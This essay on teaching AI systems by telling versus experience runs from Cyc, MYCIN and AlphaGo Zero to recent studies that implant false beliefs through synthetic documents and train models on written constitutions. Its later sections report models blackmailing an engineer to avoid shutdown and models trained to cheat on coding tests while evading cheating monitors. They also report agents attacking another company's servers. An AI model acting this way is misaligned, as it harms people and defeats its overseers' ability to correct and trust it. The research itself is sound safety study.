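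The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", as *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports. Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author in 2023, is more sympathetic. In *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, he credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make reasoning with explicit statements work, while admitting that many people dismiss the project. Outsiders could never examine Cyc properly, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that it had little influence on research, possibly because it was a closed system.

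These verdicts are compatible if we separate what Cyc could deduce from what Lenat hoped it would learn. Cyc drew correct conclusions that nobody had entered, so hand-written knowledge can support some transfer. But it failed to become a program that could educate itself on the timetable Lenat had set.

Explicit facts are still useful in computing, but they are mostly of a different kind from Cyc's. According to *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), commercially successful collections such as Google's knowledge graph record relationships between real things and leave out everyday common sense. Lenat, who died in 2023, spent his last months arguing that language models needed a partner like Cyc. He and Marcus pointed out that ChatGPT had said that Romeo kills himself, then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. But they conceded that Cyc's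 knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and that it could not converse nearly as well as ChatGPT, and language models have improved enormously since.

### Why students could not learn from MYCIN's rules

Cyc's builders wanted it to cover everything that people take for granted. Expert systems, the dominant commercial form of AI in the 1980s, covered one specialty each. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used about 450 if–then rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. In *Antimicrobial selection by a computer*, Victor Yu and colleagues (1979) asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. The judges found MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five Stanford specialists.

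William Clancey, a computer scientist in the same group, thought rules this good should also be useful for teaching. His program GUIDON gave a medical student a case that MYCIN had already solved. The student asked for test results and proposed diagnoses, and GUIDON compared these with MYCIN's reasoning and offered help. But Clancey concluded in *The epistemology of a rule-based expert system* (1983) that the rules were unsuitable for teaching, because much of what their writers knew was missing or hidden in the way the rules were written.

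MYCIN's rules didn't include the reasons behind them. One rule was not to give tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently, but MYCIN could apply the rule without that information. A student who knows the reason can remember the rule more easily, and can also see that stained teeth might be acceptable if the drug would save a child's life. A student who doesn't know it is like Yudkowsky's apprentice shepherd, who has learned what to do with the pebbles but not why.

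The strategy was hidden in the order of the conditions. One rule suggested likely bacteria if a patient with bacterial meningitis was over 17 and an alcoholic. Age did not affect which bacteria were likely. The rule's author put the age condition before the alcoholism condition so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. Similarly, the rules had MYCIN establish that the patient had meningitis, then whether it was bacterial, and only then consider particular bacteria. This is a sensible way to narrow down a diagnosis, but no rule stated it, so GUIDON could not explain it.

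Clancey and Reed Letsinger therefore designed NEOMYCIN, which kept medical facts separate from general instructions for diagnosis. It had an explicit classification of diseases, and its instructions included when to compare competing explanations and when to look for a more specific one. It was also meant to reason more like a doctor, who forms a few hypotheses early and asks questions to choose between them, whereas MYCIN had worked backwards from its goal through every rule that might apply.

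MYCIN could act on its rules because it applied them in exactly the intended order, kept them all in memory and handled only the kinds of case they were written for. Students forget rules, meet unexpected cases and have to decide what to ask next. The doctors who wrote the rules could supply the reasons from their own training, so they may not have noticed that the rules left them out. Clancey analysed what the rules contained but did not compare the test scores of students taught with and without the reasons, so some students may have been able to work them out.

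### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The board game Go allows a more direct comparison between human knowledge and a program's own experience. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, first learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

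Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had no human games to learn from. It started with the rules and made random moves, as Silver and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. For each position, its neural network produced candidate moves and an estimate of who would win. A search then used the rules to try out promising sequences, and usually found better moves than the network had. The researchers trained the network to predict both the moves the search chose and the eventual winner, which improved the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

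AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler search, so the score does not measure the harm done by human examples. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used much the same methods but started from human games and some hand-designed features. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. The human-trained network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

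AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard human sequences on its own and later replaced some of them with others. It was slow to understand ladders, long chases across the board that people teach to beginners. Telling is evidently a quick way to pass on some knowledge, even to a learner that could eventually acquire it without being told.

Self-play can also leave gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong program that had learned mainly by playing itself. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, often by getting it to lose a large ring of stones, although ordinary amateurs could beat the new program. A strong amateur then learned the trick and used it without a computer's help. Millions of games had not corrected KataGo's weakness because its opponents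 shared it.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains programs through reward, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building researchers' own knowledge into a program helps at first and satisfies the researchers. But he says such programs later stop improving, and general methods that can use far more computing power overtake them. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only methods of search and learning that can discover this complexity.

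Cyc fits this description well, but AlphaGo Zero did not start from nothing. People gave it the rules of Go, which define exactly which moves are legal and who has won. Everything else it knew about the game followed from those rules, though no person could have worked it out. In that sense it is also an extreme success for telling, and for McCarthy's idea of a program that draws consequences from what it is told. Marcus also objected in 2018 that AlphaGo Zero's designers had built in a method of searching through possible moves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people also design the structure of vision networks, which helps the networks recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture.

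DeepMind partly answered the objection about rules with MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2020. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of looking them up in the rules, and it played Go at least as well as its predecessor. But during training, it still relied on an exact copy of the game to determine which moves were legal and who had won.

Most subjects have no such copy. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go in three days, which would take a person about 560 years at one game an hour, day and night. Its mistakes wasted only electricity, and the rules always made clear who had won. MYCIN could not have learned to treat meningitis this way, because no simulator can reliably predict whether a different antibiotic would have saved a patient, and nobody would let it experiment on millions of real patients.

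Sutton's lesson is harder to apply to language models, because they use enormous computing power to learn from what people have written. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models too might lose out to systems that learn from their own experience.

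## Language models trained on written facts and rules

Lenat's staff wrote Cyc's knowledge by hand, one rule at a time. Engineers instead train a language model to predict what comes next in text that people wrote for one another. They first split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more likely.

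Suppose a recipe says to bake a cake at 350°F, and the model gives "350" a probability of 0.20. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability, here −ln 0.20 ≈ 1.61. One correction might raise the probability to 0.21, which lowers the error to 1.56, and training on other recipes lowers it further. The content comes from telling, since people wrote the recipes, but the model learns it gradually, through many guesses and corrections. Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, compares the model's early guesses to a child's failed attempts to say a word.

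### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

Researchers study how models learn a single fact or rule by training them on synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts about it. They often choose a false fact because a model may already know a true one. Some safety tests also need a model that is mistaken about its situation, such as one that does not realise it is being tested.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F. The method has four steps:

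1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the fact is true, including the reasons for it and what follows from it.
2. A language model lists kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, thinks of particular documents of each kind, writes them, and then criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers add an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short marker in front of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the fact when answering unrelated questions.
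4. They train the model on the mixture, using the same small corrections as before.

In the main experiments, the model trained on 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

Slocum and colleagues compared this with two methods that take less computation. The first states the fact in the prompt, the text that a model reads at the start of a conversation, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The second, a program called AlphaEdit, alters the weights directly to replace one association with another, such as 350 with 450.

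### Three tests of depth

A model can repeat a sentence it has only memorised. Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether a model believed the new fact, meaning that it treated the fact like those it had learned in ordinary training.

They first tested transfer, meaning whether the model used the fact when nobody mentioned it. They asked the cake model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Models trained on the documents generally passed, as did models with the fact in their prompt. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of the fact but not the others.

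The second test was whether the models kept the fact when challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the mistake in a text that stated the fact, and had another language model argue against it for four turns. Models with the fact in their prompt often gave it up. Those trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. When the researchers taught false facts to Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, longer reasoning did not consistently make it less likely to accept them. In one case the model noted that 350°F was common advice and still settled on 450°F.

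For the third test, the researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to distinguish true statements from false ones by the activity they produce. After the document training, the probe generally classified the new falsehoods as true and the corresponding truths as false. But the results were much the same when a falsehood was only in the prompt, so they could not be used to distinguish a firm belief from a weak one.

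A stricter probe for falsehoods implanted in a smaller model detected most of them. It missed all those about events too recent for the model's original training, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. The model may not have disbelieved even the falsehoods that the probe detected, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to traces of that difference.

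The documents worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text stating the law, it correctly identified the law as the error. Some of the children Vosniadou interviewed were inconsistent about gravity in a similar way. For the models, researchers could also measure the earlier knowledge. The higher the probability a model assigned to the false answer before training, the better the training worked. That probability accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most of the tests.

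### Why one text is not enough

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents, starting with ones that were vague, contradicted the description of the imaginary world, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and more direct in stating the fact improved the results considerably. Making them more realistic mattered much less. It also made little difference whether they quoted famous institutions, invented ones or none.

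The researchers also tested variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions had produced them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on the paraphrases did about as well as the others when asked about the fact directly, but they used it much less when answering related questions. Schwartz and Bransford's students showed the same gap between recognising an idea and using it.

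Models typically began to accept a fact after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible facts needed the most. Even 2,000 documents about a single fact contain about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, the length of eight novels. If the fact was plausible, training many times on a small set of documents could replace training once on a large set. For one highly implausible fact, though, acceptance was 80 per cent after training once on 40,000 documents but only 50 per cent after training repeatedly on 2,000.

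One clear statement of a fact has almost no effect on a language model, and training it on thousands of rewordings mainly teaches it to repeat the statement. Seeing the fact in different kinds of documents, such as an oven manual, a safety notice and a bakery's accounts, helps the model use it. A single text has to leave out most of the fact's connections to other things, and varied documents restore many of them. These documents are still only words, so a learner can get from telling alone some of the variety that people usually get from experience.

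The numbers do not apply to human readers, who can learn from one sentence that a train leaves from platform 3. People also add connections themselves as they read, which Matuschak complained books leave to chance. The weight corrections in this kind of training include no such step.

### A fact in the prompt

A language model can also use a sentence after reading it once, if the sentence is in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested how firmly a model can hold a fact given this way. They counted a response as a success only if the model acted on the fact and presented it as its own knowledge. The original model, Qwen3-8B, hardly ever succeeded. It often went along with the fact but nearly always cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions it scored 0.09, where 1 would mean success every time.

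Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about other false facts, with the relevant fact at the top of each document. This taught the model what to do with any fact in that position. When they put a new false fact there, the model's score rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. On questions about a fact's consequences, it did nearly as well as models each trained on 10,000 documents about that one fact, except for facts about very recent events.

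In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, then said that authoritative sources contradicted it. A model given the fact in its prompt abandoned the fact more often than models trained on it. Extra training narrowed this gap, but it rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which was also part of what the researchers were measuring. They warn that this makes the improved scores harder to trust.

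So one sentence can have a large effect on a learner that has practised with thousands of similar sentences, though the result is less secure than after long training on the fact itself. Long training also has drawbacks. The models trained on one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that does not exist, while the model trained to use its prompt kept most of this ability. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites other studies in which training on synthetic documents damaged a model's general abilities and made its preferences less coherent.

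### Rules, examples and cheese

A rule is harder to teach than a fact, because the learner has to act on it in situations that nobody described. AI companies write long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The companies usually teach these rules by training the model on examples of good behaviour, such as conversations in which it politely refuses to do something dangerous.

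Examples can be ambiguous. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with conversations in which a model prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. This might reflect a taste for cheap food, a preference for American things, or only an opinion about cheese. The learners who watched demonstrations in Sumers and colleagues' game had the same difficulty with the pink circles.

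Li and colleagues wrote two specifications that recommended the same cheeses, one because it valued affordable things and the other because it valued American things. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on synthetic documents discussing a different specification, and then trained both on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other copy gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these wider preferences less strongly.

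The researchers then tried the method on a more serious problem. In the test, a model works as a company's email assistant and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Li and colleagues wrote a specification explaining why an AI should not do such things. It discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and borrowed Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples were short conversations that looked nothing like the test.

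The table gives the percentage of harmful choices by two versions of the Chinese model Qwen. The examples in the middle row included written reasoning about the specification.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68 | 54 |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then examples | 5 | 7 |

Training on documents alone worked far less well than training on documents and examples together. The documents seem to have helped the models learn what the examples had in common, and the examples seem to have helped them apply what they had read. Schwartz and Bransford's students also needed both cases and an explanation, but they studied the cases first. Li and colleagues gave the models the explanation first and did not report testing the opposite order.

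Part of the documents' benefit was that models trained on them needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach a similar result. When Qwen3-32B trained on as many as 80,000 examples with written reasoning, it made almost no harmful choices, whether or not it had also trained on the documents. By then, the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

### Does it help to give the reasons?

Clancey found that MYCIN's medical rules were poor teaching material because they did not include the reasons for them. Li and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed rules to match the second's length. Adding reasons and adding detail both reduced harmful behaviour.

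The reasons had a clearer advantage in reducing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20 per cent of the time with the bare rules, 12 per cent with more detailed rules and 2 per cent with reasons. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

Anthropic faced the same question when it tried to correct Claude's behaviour. In a fictional scenario, earlier versions of the model had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did nothing wrong. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

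The researchers then generated new responses with an instruction to think carefully about ethics, honesty and human oversight, and removed the instruction before training. The model in these examples also did nothing wrong, but it more often explained its reasons. The table shows the results. Its last row is for a different kind of training, which uses examples of Claude advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma.

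| Training material | Tokens, in millions | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Good conduct | 30 | 15 |
| Good conduct with reasons | 30 | about 3 |
| More good conduct with reasons | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1 |

The advice worked as well as a set of material 28 times its size that closely resembled the test, and it produced better behaviour on a broader assessment. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

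This supports the idea that the reasons matter, but an instruction to think about ethics or a rewrite can change more about an answer than whether it includes reasons. For example, the rewritten advice may simply have been better. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

Training on scenarios like those in the test had another drawback. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on them, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved, just as an examiner who asked only for definitions would have thought Feynman's Brazilian students were well taught.

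Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and the narrator explained what the AI was thinking and why it acted. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, before any of the training on examples with reasons.

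The researchers worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. They could partly rule this out, because models that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. Even Claude Opus 4.5, however, still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. It had evidently learned a good deal about Claude's character without fully applying it to itself.

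Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can do more than examples of good conduct alone, and that combining the two seems to work best. The benefit of the documents lasted when they later trained a smaller model with rewards for harmless behaviour, although those rewards encouraged behaviour that the constitution also favoured.

### When the rewards contradict the rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) instead rewarded a model for following written rules. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on a test, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. They included the last two because the model had no such preferences beforehand, so any change would be easy to see. The model read synthetic documents about the constitution, trained on examples, and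 then received rewards for following it. By the end, it almost always chose the preferred cheeses and American companies.

The researchers then rewarded the model for breaking a rule. In one experiment, it earned rewards for answering dangerous requests rewritten as mathematics problems. They compared it with the original gpt-oss-20b, which received the same rewards but had not been trained on the constitution. After 60 rounds of training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of such requests, up from 8 per cent. The models trained on the constitution did so for 60 per cent, but after 120 rounds they had caught up with the original model. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other questions held the figure to 65 per cent. Training on a constitution without the rule about harm delayed the harmful answers for about as long, so that rule did not cause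 the delay.

The models could still state the rules they were breaking. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, they argued in their written reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34 per cent of its harmful answers. Reminding the models of the constitution did not bring back their earlier refusals.

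In the other experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks. On one set of tasks that a program could pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. On another set, AI systems checking for cheating caught these models less often than they caught the original model.

Some effects of the training survived, mostly in areas that the rewards did not target. After learning to cheat at programming, the models trained on the constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". After learning to answer dangerous requests, they lied barely more than before, while the original model's lying increased. The constitution-trained models mostly kept their cheese preferences but often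 lost their preference for America.

The written rules shaped behaviour until experience contradicted them, and then the models learned from experience. The experiments were deliberately extreme. In the first, the researchers presented half of the requests as mathematics problems and, when one of these was dangerous, rewarded harmful answers. In the second, every programming task allowed cheating. But ordinary training can reward cheating by accident. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such accidental rewards may help explain a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face, although the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

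Documents also failed to change what a model learned from cheating. Models that learn to cheat for rewards sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, perhaps because they have learned that they are systems that break rules. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this with about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses in their tests, but the wider misbehaviour still appeared.

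### Why the studies disagree about reasons

Khursheed and colleagues also compared three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons for its rules, another said that the model must follow the rules because they were in its constitution, and the third derived the rules from loyalty to America. The version made little difference to how often the models broke the rules or how they excused doing so. This seems to contradict both Li and Kutasov.

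The studies tested different kinds of reasons. In the loyal version, the model was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That gives a motive to obey the rule but doesn't help anyone decide whether a small knife counts as harm. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline exists because the drug stains growing teeth, and that reason shows when the rule applies and when to make an exception. Li and colleagues' explanations were closer to this second kind, because they dealt with the motives and arguments that lead a model to misbehave.

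The tests also differed. Li and Kutasov measured whether training carried over to new situations, while Khursheed and colleagues measured whether it withstood rewards for doing the opposite. Reasons could help training carry over without helping it withstand those rewards. Kutasov and colleagues had already said they did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one small model and trained it once on each constitution, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

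### Values from the beginning of training

All these models had finished most of their training before they read about any rules. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) asked whether starting sooner would help. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. In about a tenth of the documents, they inserted a short comment, averaging 53 tokens, in which an assistant judges the text it has just read by the standards of a constitution. Half of these documents were harmful and half were harmless.

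One model received these comments throughout its training. Another received the same comments only in the final stage, a third received them at both times, and two others never received them. All five then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant spoke in the same manner as the comments.

The models trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution more faithfully. They also did better on moral dilemmas not covered in training, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models put learning and creativity first. On the dilemmas, the model trained on the comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them late. With smaller models and less text, the difference had been about 4 points.

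Late comments protected at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering a harmful request. But this protection was easy to remove. When the researchers trained the finished models further on chemistry, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, whatever the timing of the comments. The chemistry training also weakened the models' values, although models trained on early comments still did better than those trained on late ones. Mixing in a few thousand of the earlier safety examples largely undid the damage.

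One experiment shows that the early material did more than prepare the models to imitate the later conversations. The researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model that had been trained on the comments throughout still cited that article, on average 21 per cent as often as it did after training on the full set of conversations. A model that had never been trained on the comments did not cite it at all.

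The experiment compares comments spread throughout training with comments concentrated at the end. It did not test comments placed only at the beginning, so the benefit may come from spreading them out rather than from starting early. The models are also tiny by current standards. Because their free-form answers were often hedged, the researchers had to infer the models' choices from the probabilities assigned to each option. Nobody has yet tested whether values taught this way would survive rewards like those Khursheed and colleagues used.

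### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that training on human text cannot take AI much further. They say that useful human text is running out and cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. They propose that future systems act in the world for months or years at a time and learn mostly from what happens.

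Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more, using a proof checker to identify the correct ones. Most subjects have no proof checker, but Silver and Sutton think there are plenty of other signals in the world, such as heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. They distinguish these from the approval of an expert who judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, someone who has eaten a cake is a better judge of its recipe than an expert who has only read it.

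They also point out that a system trained on text learns the writers' mistakes. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might attribute physical events to spirits. People corrected such ideas by making predictions and running experiments, and a system that can't do the same may become an "echo chamber" of what people already think.

In the interview with Patel, Sutton said that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel answered that predicting the next token and correcting the error is learning from what happens. Sutton objected that the next token is only what the model should say, and that the world does not respond to it. Comparing the model to a child learning to talk therefore overlooks the responses the child gets from other people.

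The reply to Silver and Sutton is that text already records experience. Patel illustrates this with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, make the bait, and prepare the meat without poisoning the family. Many generations learned this by trial and error, and young hunters copy what older ones do. On this view, a language model starts with the results of much human trial and error and can then learn from its own. Patel pointed out that models that began this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was still worth burning.

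Sutton accepted the point about the seal but called such learning a small addition to what people share with other animals. He expected the bitter lesson to apply again and suggested that researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into that approach. He has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

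The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Silver and Sutton write in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns everything from experience and people are part of that experience. AlphaProof itself started from human proofs. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a reply that supports Silver and Sutton's proposed direction, also acknowledges that training on human data has produced general-purpose models.

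A written record of experience is only as reliable as the experience behind it, which a reader often can't check. Slocum and colleagues' model was trained on 40,000 invented documents, attributed to bakers, that said to bake cakes at 450°F. It held to that temperature when another model argued against it, and a similar model did so after reasoning at length. A person with the same belief could find out that it was wrong by baking a cake, which would take about half an hour.
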